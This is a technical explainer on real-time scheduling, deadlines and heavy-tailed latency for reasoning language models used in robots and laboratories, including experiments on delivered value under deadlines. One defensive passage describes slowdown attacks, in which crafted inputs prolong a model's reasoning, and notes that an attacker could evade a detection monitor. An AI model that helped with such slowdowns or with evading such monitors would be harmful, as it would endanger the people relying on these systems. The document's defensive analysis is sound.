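| Task | C | Period and deadline | Load | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 2 ms | 10 ms | 20% | 2 ms |
| Obstacle detection | 15 ms | 50 ms | 30% | 19 ms |
| Route planning | 40 ms | 100 ms | 40% | 88 ms |

Route planning alone takes 40 ms. In that time, motor control runs four times and obstacle detection once, adding 8 ms and 15 ms for a total of 63 ms. In 63 ms, motor control runs seven times and obstacle detection twice, which raises the total to 84 ms. In 84 ms, motor control runs nine times, which raises the total to 88 ms. Repeating the calculation for 88 ms gives the same total. Every task meets its deadline, even though the 90% load is well above the 78% limit.

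Because the periods divide each other evenly, the rate-monotonic limit rises to 100%, so route planning could take up to 50 ms. Calculating how long a task can be allowed to take is useful when nobody knows its running time yet. *Budgeting Under-Specified Tasks for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Hammadeh, Quinton and colleagues, 2017) extends this kind of analysis to set time budgets for such tasks. The 50 ms budget here would be of little use to a reasoning model, since Qwen3-8B writes fewer than two tokens in that time on its lightly loaded graphics processor.

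Moving the model to another computer removes its load, but the model can still affect the proof. Audsley and colleagues consider tasks that must wait for a message before they can start. If task j can start up to Jⱼ late, the number of its runs becomes ⌈(r + Jⱼ)/Tⱼ⌉, because the next run can follow soon after a late one. Suppose obstacle detection waits for images sent over a network. If the images are up to 12 ms late, route planning still finishes within 88 ms. If they can be 13 ms late, obstacle detection may run a third time before route planning finishes, and route planning then takes 107 ms and misses its deadline.

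A reasoning model's response time varies by seconds, not milliseconds, so a control program should never wait for an answer, even if the model runs on separate hardware. The program can read the latest answer from a buffer and carry on without one if the buffer is empty.

### What the proofs assume about a task

Liu and Layland wrote that their most important and "least defensible" premises were that requests come at fixed intervals and that running times are constant, although they allowed a maximum running time to be used instead. The motor control program easily satisfies both premises, but a reasoning model that shares a graphics processor with other requests does not. It also conflicts with the premises of preemption and independence.

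Proving that tasks will meet their deadlines requires a worst-case execution time for every task. In the laser example, that time came from the limit of 200 points. A reasoning model also runs in a loop, with one pass per token, but nobody can calculate from the prompt how many passes it will need. Capping the number of tokens limits the number of passes, but the model may not have an answer when it reaches the cap.

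A robot would probably consult a reasoning model only when it meets something unusual, but such irregular requests are less of a problem. The analysis by Audsley and colleagues needs only a minimum time between requests, which a designer can enforce by refusing any request that comes too early. On a shared server, however, someone would have to enforce a minimum for every other user too.

If the processor has to finish each pass through the model before it can switch tasks, it can preempt the model only between passes. At 35.8 tokens per second, one pass of Qwen3-8B takes about 28 ms. If the robot's motor control ran on the same graphics processor, the wait for a pass to end would be B in the response-time equation. Motor control needs 2 ms and has a deadline of 10 ms, so B can be at most 8 ms, and the task could miss its deadline even at a very low load. The same wait would hardly matter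 for a task with a deadline of one second.

When a processor cannot interrupt a job, finishing one job early can make another miss its deadline, as a case in the Florida State University notes shows. Suppose a server handles one request at a time and always picks the waiting request with the nearest deadline. A long request is waiting, and an urgent one will arrive in 3 seconds. If the current request takes 4 seconds, the urgent one has arrived by the time it ends and goes next. If the current request takes only 2 seconds, the server starts the long one, and the urgent one has to wait for it. A test in which every answer takes its maximum time would miss this failure.

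Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy on a shared server. In Liu and Layland's model, other tasks can make a task wait but do not change its running time, C. A server that works on many requests at once has no fixed C, because each request slows the others, as it did in Barazandeh and colleagues' measurements. Bounding the running time therefore requires bounding the number of other requests. Reserving a graphics processor for the robot would do this, but would leave expensive hardware idle between questions.

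Scheduling researchers have long dealt with programs that break some of these rules, and they have relaxed the original guarantee in several ways.

### Allowing a limited number of misses

*Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) introduced a model for systems that can tolerate "a clearly specified degree of missed deadlines". A common weakly hard constraint allows at most m misses in any K consecutive runs, such as two misses in any ten. This is stricter than an average miss rate of 20%, which would allow a hundred misses in a row after four hundred successes.

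How many missed deadlines a machine can tolerate depends on how the system handles each one. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) consider either stopping a late computation or letting it continue into the next period and skipping the run due then. Until a new command arrives, the actuators can either hold the previous one or go to zero. Once the designer has chosen among these options, each period multiplies the machine's state by a matrix that depends on whether a new command arrived. Vreman and colleagues then calculate the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth per period that any permitted sequence of hits and misses can produce. If it is below 1, deviations die away for every permitted sequence.

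The calculation is simple for a system whose state is a single number. In Shin and Kim's example, a new command reduced the error to about 40% within one period, and without control the error grew by 5% per period. If the actuators go to zero after a miss, 18 misses after each new command leave 0.4 × 1.05¹⁸, or about 96%, of the original error, so the system is still just stable. If they hold the previous command instead, three misses after each new command make it unstable. Going to zero is not always better, though, because a motor driving a fan against air resistance, for example, would slow down.

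A constraint with fixed m and K can be too pessimistic if misses come in rare bursts. In *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control*, Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues (2019) describe a loop that normally loses one command in ten, but four in ten during occasional short bursts. The loop remains stable, but a fixed guarantee that allows four misses in ten can't show this, because the loop would be unstable if the burst never ended. Gaukler and colleagues track an upper bound on the deviation, which falls while commands arrive and rises while they don't. To calculate it, they need to know only how fast the deviation shrinks in normal operation and how fast it can grow during misses. The bound is a single number, so a system can update it while running. A designer could use it to decide when a loop has enough margin to go without new commands for a while.

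Allowing some missed deadlines can also make time for a safety check. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes running a control program twice and comparing the results to detect hardware errors. If the results differ, the program runs a third time. In the paper's example, four tasks share a processor, and there is time for the second run but not the third. The designer would have to give up the check under hard deadlines, but can keep it if the controller tolerates two misses in ten.

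A weakly hard constraint would let a reasoning model miss a deadline occasionally, but it requires a guarantee about how often this happens. Bernat and Cayssials (2001) specify in *Guaranteed On-Line Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* that the number of misses must be "bounded and guaranteed off-line", that is, before the system runs. A measured miss rate does not provide this guarantee. If 5% of a model's answers are late, independently of each other, there is still a 1.2% chance that three or more answers in a given group of ten will be late. The chance is probably higher on a busy server, because the same congestion delays many answers in a row.

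The stability results also concern controllers unlike a reasoning model. Vreman and colleagues assume a linear controller, whose command is a fixed weighted sum of measurements and stored values. Gaukler and colleagues allow nonlinear systems, but only if a small change in the state has a limited effect on the next state. A tiny change in input can switch a reasoning model's choice from braking to swerving.

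### Giving a late result a value

A time/utility function assigns a value to a result based on when it arrives. The value drops to zero as soon as a firm deadline passes, but declines gradually after a soft deadline.

Braking combines a deadline with a gradual decline. By the earlier formula for the impact speed, a vehicle that starts to brake a time δ after its deadline still loses this share of its kinetic energy before it hits the obstacle:

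1 − 2aδ/v

For the earlier vehicle at 15 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, a braking command keeps its full value until the deadline at 1.6 seconds. Its value then falls linearly to zero, so a scheduler with this function would still use a command that is slightly late.

A scheduler that uses such functions is designed to maximize total value. Suppose two requests are waiting for a server that handles one at a time. A routine question needs 8 seconds, is due in 10 seconds and is worth 1 point. A question about an obstacle needs 9 seconds, is due in 12 seconds and is worth 5 points. The server can finish only one on time. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling picks the routine question and earns 1 point, while a scheduler that compares values picks the obstacle question and earns 5.

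A server running a reasoning model could drop any question whose answer has lost its value and use the time for another. It would need an estimate of how long each answer will take, though not a strict upper bound, and someone would have to set the values. The guarantee is also weaker, because a high total value can hide one disastrous miss among many successes, so tasks with hard deadlines should be left out of the sum. Stankovic and Ramamritham separate them in this way, requiring that critical tasks always meet their deadlines. For the others, they suggest either maximising total value or setting quotas, for example 97% on time for noncritical tasks whose late results are worthless and 95% for those with soft deadlines. Measurements could show that a reasoning model meets such a quota.

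### Guaranteeing only part of a computation

Imprecise computation divides a task into a mandatory part, which produces an acceptable result, and an optional part, which improves it. The schedulability test covers only the mandatory part. The optional part gets whatever time remains, and the scheduler may cut it off at any point. The robot's route planner, for example, could find a safe route in its guaranteed 40 ms and use up to 10 ms more to look for a shorter one.

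Stankovic and Ramamritham propose an arrangement that suits a slow, complicated program. The program runs as fast as it can, with no guarantee of when it will finish, and a separate error handler can bring the system to a safe state in a known time C. If D is the deadline and the program has not finished by D − C, the handler starts and finishes by D. For the vehicle at 15 m/s, D is 1.6 seconds. If the handler needs at most 0.02 seconds to issue a brake command, the program has 1.58 seconds to finish.

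This would let a designer use a reasoning model whose worst-case execution time is unknown. Only the handler needs a bound on its execution time, and it must be able to start on time whatever the model is doing. Stankovic and Ramamritham suggest that the handler might have its own subsystem. Splitting the model's reasoning into a mandatory and an optional part is harder, because the model would have to produce a usable answer early and then improve it, as an anytime algorithm does.

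Whether errors add up from one run to the next also matters. A longer route on one trip does not lengthen the next one. But if the model is always late and the handler stops the robot each time, the robot stays safe but never completes a delivery.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems*, describe a road crossing with the same separation between safety and progress. Self-driving cars request permission to cross from a central computer by radio, and the computer decides the order. They proved that two cars on conflicting routes never enter the crossing at the same time, however long the messages take. Their proof that every car eventually gets across requires a known upper bound on the message delay. In their traffic simulations, the crossing worked much better than a traditional one as long as the maximum delay stayed within about 500 ms. A reasoning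 model could choose the order of the cars if the same protocol kept conflicting cars apart, since slow answers would then cause queues rather than collisions.

### Separating critical tasks from the rest

Mixed-criticality scheduling is for processors that run both critical and less critical tasks. As Lipari and Palopoli describe it, each critical task has a time budget for normal operation. If a critical task exceeds its budget, the system discards all the less critical tasks so that the critical ones can finish.

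Suppose obstacle detection normally takes 15 ms but could take 30 ms in a very crowded corridor. The robot's total load would then rise from 90% to 120%. If route planning is the less critical task, the system drops it, and the load falls to 80%. Obstacle detection then finishes within 38 ms, before its 50 ms deadline. The designer does not have to buy a processor that can run every task in the worst case.

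Rate-monotonic scheduling assigns priority by period rather than criticality, so the task with the longest period ranks last even if it matters most. A slow reasoning model would therefore get the lowest priority, regardless of what depends on it.

Mixed-criticality scheduling would let a reasoning model share a processor with critical tasks, provided the model is treated as a less critical task. The critical tasks still need trustworthy worst-case execution times. The system must also be able to take the processor away from the model immediately, and no critical task may depend on the model's answer. Lipari and Palopoli note that the method gives no control over what happens to the less critical tasks. The robot would therefore be most likely to lose its reasoning model in a crowded corridor, where it might need the model most. Making the model a critical task would avoid this, but the model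 would then need its own worst-case execution time.

Resource reservations are a gentler way of isolating tasks. Each task gets a budget Q of processor time in every period P, and a task that needs more has to wait for its next budget. With reservations, only the task that runs too long misses its deadlines in Lipari and Palopoli's example with the 98.3% load. A designer could give a reasoning model the robot's remaining 10 ms in every 100 ms without endangering the other three tasks. An answer that takes 39 seconds to compute without interruption would then take about six and a half minutes.

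## How long a reasoning model can take at worst

To prove that a task meets its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time. For language models, developers usually publish an average or a percentile instead. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a paper on scheduling self-driving cars' computations on nearby servers, reports 27 calls to a model with a mean latency of 3.0 seconds and a 95th percentile of 4.3 seconds. Neither figure is an upper limit on how long the next call can take, and one or two of the 27 calls took longer than 4.3 seconds.

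Even if nothing about the server or the questions changes, the next call has a 1 in 28 chance of being slower than all 27 before it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is late, a developer would have to see about 3,000 answers in a row arrive on time. High percentiles are also hard to measure because they depend on only the slowest few calls, such as the slowest three of 300 for the 99th percentile. Barazandeh and colleagues sent 300 questions to Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking turned off, once alongside another request and once alone. The median latency was 1.0 seconds both times, but the 99th percentile was 2.3 seconds in one case and 4.2 in the other.

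A hard deadline needs an upper bound, which requires an argument that covers every possible run, such as the argument based on the 200-point limit of the delivery robot's laser scanner. A percentile is enough for a quota, such as 97% of answers on time.

### Why the length is unknown until the end

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server draws one of them. One of these tokens ends the output. The length of an answer depends on when the server draws that token, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths.

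A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but would still have to run the model to learn how long its output will be. The robot's next camera image is a new prompt, so earlier runs don't settle the length of the next one. Runs are also hard to repeat exactly on a shared server. Barazandeh and colleagues used the same random seeds under light and heavy load, and the answers produced with thinking still differed.

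*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured how much the length of a model's answers to the same prompt varies. The researchers generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. For the average prompt, the 90th percentile of the length was 4.62 times the median and the 99th percentile was 10.77 times. A distribution is called heavy-tailed when very large values are this common.

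The researchers then compared the lengths with several standard distributions. The best match was the log-t distribution, in which the length is

L = exp(μ + σY)

Here exp(μ) is the median length, σ sets the spread, and Y follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. In a statistical test, answer lengths showed no significant deviation from the resulting distribution of lengths for 93.1% of the prompts. For the log-normal distribution, where Y is normally distributed instead, the share was only 60.3%. But only about one of the 100 answers per prompt lies beyond the 99th percentile, so the test provides little evidence about the most extreme lengths.

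The paper also offers an explanation for the heavy tail. If an answer had the same chance p of ending at every token, the chance that it was still running after n tokens would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly. However, p differs between answers. A model that has opened a bracket in a piece of structured data, for example, is very unlikely to stop before closing it. The researchers assume that the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), with a constant c as the factor. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p then gives, for large n,

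P(L > n) ≈ c·Γ(α) / n^α

where Γ(α) is a fixed number for a given α. Suppose 1% of answers exceed some length. With a constant p, only 0.01% would exceed twice that length. With α = 2, 0.25% would.

These were chat prompts, and a reasoning model that answers one narrow kind of question may vary less. In Barazandeh and colleagues' lightly loaded test, Qwen3-8B took 39.4 seconds on average to answer in thinking mode, with a 90th percentile of 69.5 seconds. But at least one of the 72 answers reached the 8,192-token limit, about six times the average length.

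### Setting a deadline in a heavy tail

Suppose the lengths of the answers to the delivery robot's questions follow a log-t distribution with a median of 300 tokens and a 99th percentile 10.77 times the median. The t-distribution has 3.5 degrees of freedom, the value the researchers settled on. Assume also that the server cuts off any answer that reaches 8,192 tokens and always runs at Qwen3-8B's light-load speed.

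| Deadline set at | Tokens | Deadline | Late answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the median | 300 | 10 s | 50% |
| the mean | 440 | 14 s | 27% |
| the 95th percentile | 1,100 | 33 s | 5% |
| the 99th percentile | 3,230 | 92 s | 1% |
| the token limit | 8,192 | 231 s | none, but 0.4% cut off |

If the deadline is set at the mean, more than a quarter of the answers are late. The mean depends on the token limit, because a log-t distribution has no finite mean without one. If the deadline is set at the 95th percentile, 5% of answers are late, and a delivery that takes 20 answers has a 64% chance of at least one late answer.

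Late answers also tend to be very late. With the deadline set at the 95th percentile of token counts, a third of late answers need more than twice as many tokens as it allows. If every token had the same chance of being the last, only one in twenty would. Extending the deadline a little therefore makes few of these answers arrive on time, and reducing the share of late answers from 5% to 1% requires nearly tripling the deadline.

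### What other requests do to the latency

The table assumes a constant speed, but Qwen3-8B's speed roughly halved when Barazandeh and colleagues raised the load on their server, which used a single A6000 graphics processor. They sent bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests. Six requests in each burst were decisions to accept or reject a laboratory sample, and the others, all with thinking on, only created load. If an answer arrived 45 seconds or more after the burst began, it counted as late and the system rejected the sample. The researchers ran the test on 12 server reservations, which gave 72 scored answers with thinking and 72 without at each load.

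| Thinking answers, averages | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start of burst to sending | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Sending to first token | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Generating the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Valid and on time at 45 s | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Output of the whole server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |

The number of valid thinking answers that arrived on time fell from 57 to 1, while the server's total output tripled. An operator who watched only total output would have concluded that the server was doing better.

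Heavy load added 48 seconds to the average thinking answer. About 0.6 seconds came before the client sent the request, and 7.4 seconds came between sending and the first token, mostly in the queue. The remaining 40.1 seconds came during generation, with 38.4 due to slower generation and only 1.7 due to longer answers. The server produces one token for each of many requests in each pass, which raises its total output but makes each pass take longer.

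All answers without thinking were on time under both light and heavy load, although heavy load raised their average latency from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds, mostly because the wait for the first token was longer. Each decision scored 1 for a correct acceptance, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a rejection. Answers without thinking averaged 0.28 per decision under both loads. Answers with thinking averaged 0.19 under light load and about zero under heavy load, where the system rejected nearly every sample.

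By the earlier formula, an answer can meet a deadline of s seconds only if its length n is at most r(s − t₀) tokens. Under light load, t₀ was 2.1 seconds, measured from the start of the burst, and the speed r was 35.8 tokens per second, so the limit for a 45-second deadline was about 1,540 tokens. Under heavy load, t₀ was 10.0 seconds and r was 17.4 tokens per second, which lowered the limit to about 610 tokens. The median thinking answer under heavy load had about 1,260 tokens, about twice the limit.

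The formula can't guarantee that an answer will be on time when its inputs are averages. Applied to the actual answer lengths, it predicts that 11% of the thinking answers would be on time under heavy load, but only 1.4% were. The rest of that 11% were short enough, but they started later or ran more slowly than average.

Synchronised bursts are also a harsh test. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, 56 simulated laboratories sent non-thinking requests when their work required them, and no lasting queue formed at the server. The exact percentages therefore apply to one model, one processor and an artificial load.

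### Does a token cap supply the missing bound?

If the server stops every answer after N tokens, the latency is at most

t₀,max + N/r_min

where t₀,max is the longest possible wait for the first token and r_min the lowest possible speed. The cap fixes N but neither of the other two. With the average figures from the experiment, an answer that reaches the 8,192-token cap takes 231 seconds under light load and 480 under heavy load.

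The wait for the first token can even grow without limit when every answer has a maximum length, as Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, showed. A server stores intermediate results for every token of a request until the answer is complete. With a prompt of l tokens and an output of o tokens, the stored amount grows from l + 1 to l + o, one token per step. Over its lifetime the request therefore uses

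lo + o(o + 1)/2

units of memory, where a unit is the space for one token during one step. If new requests need more memory per step, on average, than the server has, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts, whatever the scheduler does.

Suppose the server has room for 100,000 tokens, and each request has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,400. Each request uses about 2.4 million units, so the server can complete at most one every 24 steps, or one every 1.4 seconds at 17.4 steps per second. If requests keep arriving faster than that, the waiting time grows without limit, even though every answer stops at 1,400 tokens. Doubling the answer length nearly triples the memory use because of the squared term.

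When the server in Dong and Cao's model runs out of memory partway through, it puts the newest requests back in the queue, so a request can lose work already done on it. They limit how many requests may start at each step, which makes overflows rare but not impossible.

A cap low enough to meet the 45-second deadline under heavy load, about 610 tokens, would also have cut off 89% of the thinking answers. In another of Barazandeh and colleagues' tests, an answer reached the cap before the deadline and was empty. An empty answer is as useless to the controller as a late one, but the failure may come sooner, which leaves more time for the fallback.

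A token cap comes closer to a real bound on response time if the robot has a graphics processor to itself. Qwen3-8B generated about 39 tokens per second while handling a single request. If the first token arrived within 2 seconds, a cap of about 1,650 tokens would keep the answer within 45 seconds. But that speed is a measurement, not a proven minimum, and each pass through the model takes slightly longer as the text grows, so a designer would have to measure the slowest passes at the full length and add a margin.

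### Predicting the length instead

Another approach is to predict the length of each answer before generating it. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2026) does this with a small language model, then converts the predicted length into seconds using a formula fitted to measured running times. If the estimate exceeds the time available, the system discards part of the stored data from the prompt, which speeds up each pass but can make the answer worse.

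To be cautious, Fan and colleagues multiply the predicted length by a factor and call the resulting time the worst-case execution time. This isn't a worst case in the scheduling-theory sense, because an answer can still exceed the enlarged prediction unless the token cap stops it first. In the delivery robot's example, if the system predicted the median of 300 tokens and used a factor of 3, about 7% of answers would still be longer than 900 tokens.

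Predictors are better at ranking requests by length than at bounding how long each will take. In *LEAP*, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) tested their predictor on three models and three collections of prompts. Its average error was between 63 and 172 tokens, or about 2 to 5 seconds at 35.8 tokens per second. They point out that a server that runs short requests first mainly needs to tell a 50-token answer from a 500-token one. They also found that several earlier predictors ranked requests much worse when the prompts came from a different field than the training data. A robot is most likely to consult a reasoning model in an unusual situation, where a predictor has the least training data.

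### Servers that take urgency into account

Many servers handle requests in the order they arrive, so a question about tomorrow's route can delay one about a person in the way. Newer systems give urgent requests priority.

*TimelyLLM* (Ling, Chen and Zhong, 2024) uses the fact that a model often writes a plan faster than a robot can carry it out. When the model has written one complete command, such as "move forward", the server sends it to the robot and pauses the model's work on the plan. The server then works on other requests and tries to resume the plan before the robot has finished moving.

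Each request comes with a time/utility function. An urgent request, such as one to avoid a person, is worth 2 points if the robot starts to act within 0.2 seconds, and its value then falls steadily to zero at 0.5 seconds. An ordinary request is worth 1 point up to 1 second and nothing at 1.5 seconds. The server prioritizes requests that should yield the most value for the least generating time and have the least time to spare.

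In tests with recorded drone tasks on one graphics processor, urgent requests achieved 81.5% of the maximum value, compared with 59.5% on a server that took requests in order of arrival. The improvement is clear, but it's an average under a particular load. Ling and colleagues do estimate a worst-case execution time before adding a request to those already running. They divide the number of tokens a command may still need by the server's recent speed, so the estimate will be too low if the server then slows down.

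The method also suits short plans better than long reasoning. The drone plans were about 20 tokens long, and the first command came early. A reasoning model writes all its thinking before the first command, so the robot has nothing to carry out until the thinking ends.

*Kairos* (Dai, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is a scheduling system for fleets of robots that run vision-language-action models and similar systems. It gives priority to the robot that has spent the largest share of its task waiting for the server, and it decides how many movements from each answer the robot should execute before it needs a new one. It reduced average task time by between 31.8% and 66.5% compared with existing scheduling methods.

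The models in this test produce a whole sequence of movements in a fixed number of steps, so they avoid the problem of unknown length. Requests still have to wait in a queue, however, and Dai and colleagues don't guarantee a maximum wait for any single request. The time a request has already waited is also an imperfect guide to its urgency, since a robot that has just met a person may need an answer quickly even if it has hardly waited at all.

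Firm-Deadline Tool Control, a 2026 system by Öztürk and Artuner, changes the work a model does rather than the order in which requests run. According to Barazandeh and colleagues, it predicts whether an answer can meet its deadline, then lets the model use either many tools or a restricted set. *JITServe*, also from 2026, schedules requests of uncertain length to maximise the output that meets its time targets. All four systems can make late answers rarer, which helps with firm and soft deadlines, but none provides the upper bound on response time that a hard deadline requires.

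### Deliberate slowdown

Attackers can also craft inputs that prolong a model's reasoning. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 6.96 times. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 5 seconds would take about 35. Such attacks undermine measured percentiles in particular, because these are valid only if future inputs resemble those in the test, and an attacker chooses inputs that don't.

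One defence is a budget that software outside the model enforces, unlike an effort setting or a sentence in the prompt. A token cap on the server limits how much computing one request can take from the others. A timer on the robot also limits the time spent in the queue and on the network. When the timer expires, the server should cancel the request, because continuing to generate the abandoned answer would slow other requests. An attacker can still make the budget run out, so the robot may stop repeatedly for no good reason.

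Detecting an excessively long answer early could save some of the waiting time. Han and colleagues found that signs of one appear within the first 32 tokens, which Qwen3-8B writes in about 2 seconds even under heavy load. A monitor that recognised these signs could switch to the fallback long before the deadline. But Han and colleagues used them to study attacks and did not test them as a defence, and an attacker who knew what the monitor looks for could try to avoid producing them. False alarms would also cut short some answers to difficult questions that need long reasoning. A system with such a monitor would therefore still need a timer.

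The most dependable defence is a substitute policy with a known running time. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* describes a scheduler in which a fast program assigns each computing task, and the language model only adjusts that program's settings from time to time. If the model is late, the program continues with the last approved settings or a default, so the delay doesn't hold up any task. As with Stankovic and Ramamritham's error handler, only the fast program needs a known worst-case execution time.

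## How a deadline changes the value of thinking longer

More thinking tends to make a reasoning model's answers better but more often late, so a designer who sets the thinking budget has to know how the two effects combine. The accuracy score and latency that developers usually publish are not enough to work this out, because late answers can differ systematically from on-time ones.

### Delivered value

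Delivered value is the value of the action that the system actually executes. Barazandeh and colleagues define that action as

A(s) = a if a is valid and L ≤ s, otherwise a_fb

Here a is the model's answer, L is its latency, s is the time allowed, and a_fb is the fallback. A model's delivered value is the average value of A(s) over many decisions.

By this definition, an answer that agrees with the fallback adds nothing, however quickly it arrives. Suppose the delivery robot detects a dark patch on the floor, and its fallback is to stop. If the model outputs "stop", the robot does what it would have done anyway. The model adds value only if the patch is a shadow and the answer "drive on" arrives in time.

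The researchers simulated a laboratory that makes optical fibre and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles), because they needed decisions with a known best answer to measure delivered value. A sample made at process setting x has quality 0.98·exp(−r(x − z)²), and it is good if its quality is at least 0.8. The best setting z and the sharpness r are hidden and have 42 equally likely combinations. The model receives one, three or five noisy measurements and then accepts or rejects the sample, with rejection as the fallback.

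As in the server experiment, a correct acceptance scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a rejection 0, so accepting a sample that is good with probability p scores 2p − 1 points on average. A short program can calculate p exactly and always choose the better action. Barazandeh and colleagues used this program to score the models and do not argue that a model should replace it.

### Better decisions that arrive too late

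In their first study, time did not count. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 decisions in a fast mode, with thinking off, and again in a thinking mode at low effort. Thinking cut its regret, the average shortfall from the best action, from 0.268 to 0.057 points. The researchers detected no further improvement at medium or high effort, although high effort raised the 99th-percentile latency from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

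In this study the model could also ask to continue working on the sample. Most of the fast mode's regret, 0.189 points, came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. No time was left to continue, but the prompt did not say so, and the model had to infer it from the length of each step. Thinking therefore helped partly because it let the model work out that no time was left.

The next study allowed only two answers, accept or reject, and enforced a deadline measured from when the request was sent. It used 600 new samples and collected a fresh answer for every combination of sample, mode and deadline.

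| Deadline | Advantage of thinking over fast mode, in points per decision |
|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 0.005 |
| 4 s | 0.062 |
| 6 s | 0.105 |
| 10 s | 0.098 |
| 60 s | 0.123 |

With a 2.1-second deadline, 98.8% of the fast answers were on time but only 54.5% of the thinking answers were, and the advantage of thinking had almost disappeared. The planned test compared only the shortest and longest deadlines and confirmed that the advantage was larger at the longest.

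One fibre sample had a 99.98% probability of being good. Fast mode rejected it. Thinking mode accepted it after 3.7 seconds, but the deadline was 2.1 seconds, so the system had already rejected the sample. With a 60-second deadline, in a new run, thinking mode accepted the sample after 5.2 seconds, and the system kept the fibre.

Qwen3-8B was an extreme case. On a separate set of final decisions, thinking lowered its regret from 0.277 to 0.037. But it took between 12.5 and 90.9 seconds to answer, and the process allowed only about 2 seconds, so the system could not use any of these answers.

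Thinking does not help every model this much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a regret of 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, but the difference was not statistically significant. The deadline also had no detectable effect on its results. A short deadline may do little harm to a model that already decides well without thinking, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

### Why on-time rate times average value misleads

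Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer predicts delivered value only if the late answers, had they arrived on time, would have been worth as much on average as the punctual ones.

Let T be 1 for an answer that arrives on time and 0 for a late one, and let v be the answer's gain over the fallback. Assume that all answers are valid. The multiplication gives E[T]·E[v], where E means the average over all decisions, but the system delivers E[Tv]. The two differ by the covariance of T and v, which measures how they vary together:

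B = E[T]·E[v] − E[Tv] = −Cov(T, v)

B is the amount by which the multiplication overstates the delivered gain. Let t be the share of answers on time, and v_on and v_late the average gains of punctual and late answers. Then E[v] is t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late, and E[Tv] is t·v_on. Substituting these gives

B = t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on)

In the paper's example, answers gain 0.2 points on average and half of them are on time, so multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 0.1. But suppose the model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most, so that on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The system then delivers a gain of only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The difference of 0.075 matches the formula, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3. For a given gap between on-time and late gains, the error is largest when half the answers are late, so the prediction is least reliable for deadlines near the model's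 median latency.

To test whether this happens in practice, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast and one thinking answer from Haiku for each of 1,200 new decisions, with 60 seconds allowed. They then worked out which of these same answers would have met shorter deadlines, so only timeliness changed. The results for a 2.1-second deadline were as follows:

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
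| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain of punctual answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Gain predicted by multiplying | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

The multiplication predicts a higher value for thinking than for fast mode, but thinking delivered less than half as much as fast mode. Some of the error comes from mixing different kinds of decisions. When the researchers multiplied within groups that shared the same process, number of measurements and collection batch, the prediction for thinking fell to 0.047, which is still twice the value thinking delivered.

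Even in thinking mode, 96% of Haiku's answers that met the deadline contained no thinking. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.526 points on average, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds.

These data cannot show that the thinking caused the higher gains, because some decisions may both require more thought and offer more to gain. When the researchers compared decisions that were about equally close, late answers still gained 0.194 points more than on-time ones, but the decisions may have differed in other ways.

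A repeat on 300 new decisions confirmed that late thinking answers were worth more (0.206 points against 0.066) and that multiplying overstated the advantage of thinking. It did not establish which mode was better at this deadline. Fast mode delivered 0.025 points more per decision in the original run, but thinking delivered 0.025 more in the repeat, with a confidence interval that included zero.

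### When the fallback is unsafe

Rejecting a sample is a cautious fallback. The researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late. More than half of the thinking answers missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the system would have accepted those samples regardless of the model's answer. In another of the studies, acceptance was the right choice for only 170 of 600 samples. With acceptance as the fallback, thinking delivered 0.222 points less per decision than fast mode in the original run and 0.265 less in the repeat. The delivery robot's fallback matters in the same way. A late answer only causes a delay if the robot stops, but it can cause a collision if the robot keeps driving on the previous command.

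The prediction error also changed direction at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds, where multiplying now underestimated the advantage of thinking. When the fallback is to accept, an answer improves on the fallback only when it rejects a bad sample. In the original run, rejections took a median of 2.0 seconds and acceptances took 4.6, so the answers that could help were now the ones more likely to arrive on time.

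A system can reduce its losses from late answers by requesting a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time. It executes the thinking answer if that arrives in time, the fast answer if only that one does, and the fallback if neither does. On recorded answers, this rule beat the better single mode by 0.0077 points per decision, averaged over the five deadlines, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. Nearly all the gain came at the shorter deadlines. In a live test with 600 new samples, the estimated gain was 0.0125 points, but the uncertainty interval just included zero.

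### Which model delivers most

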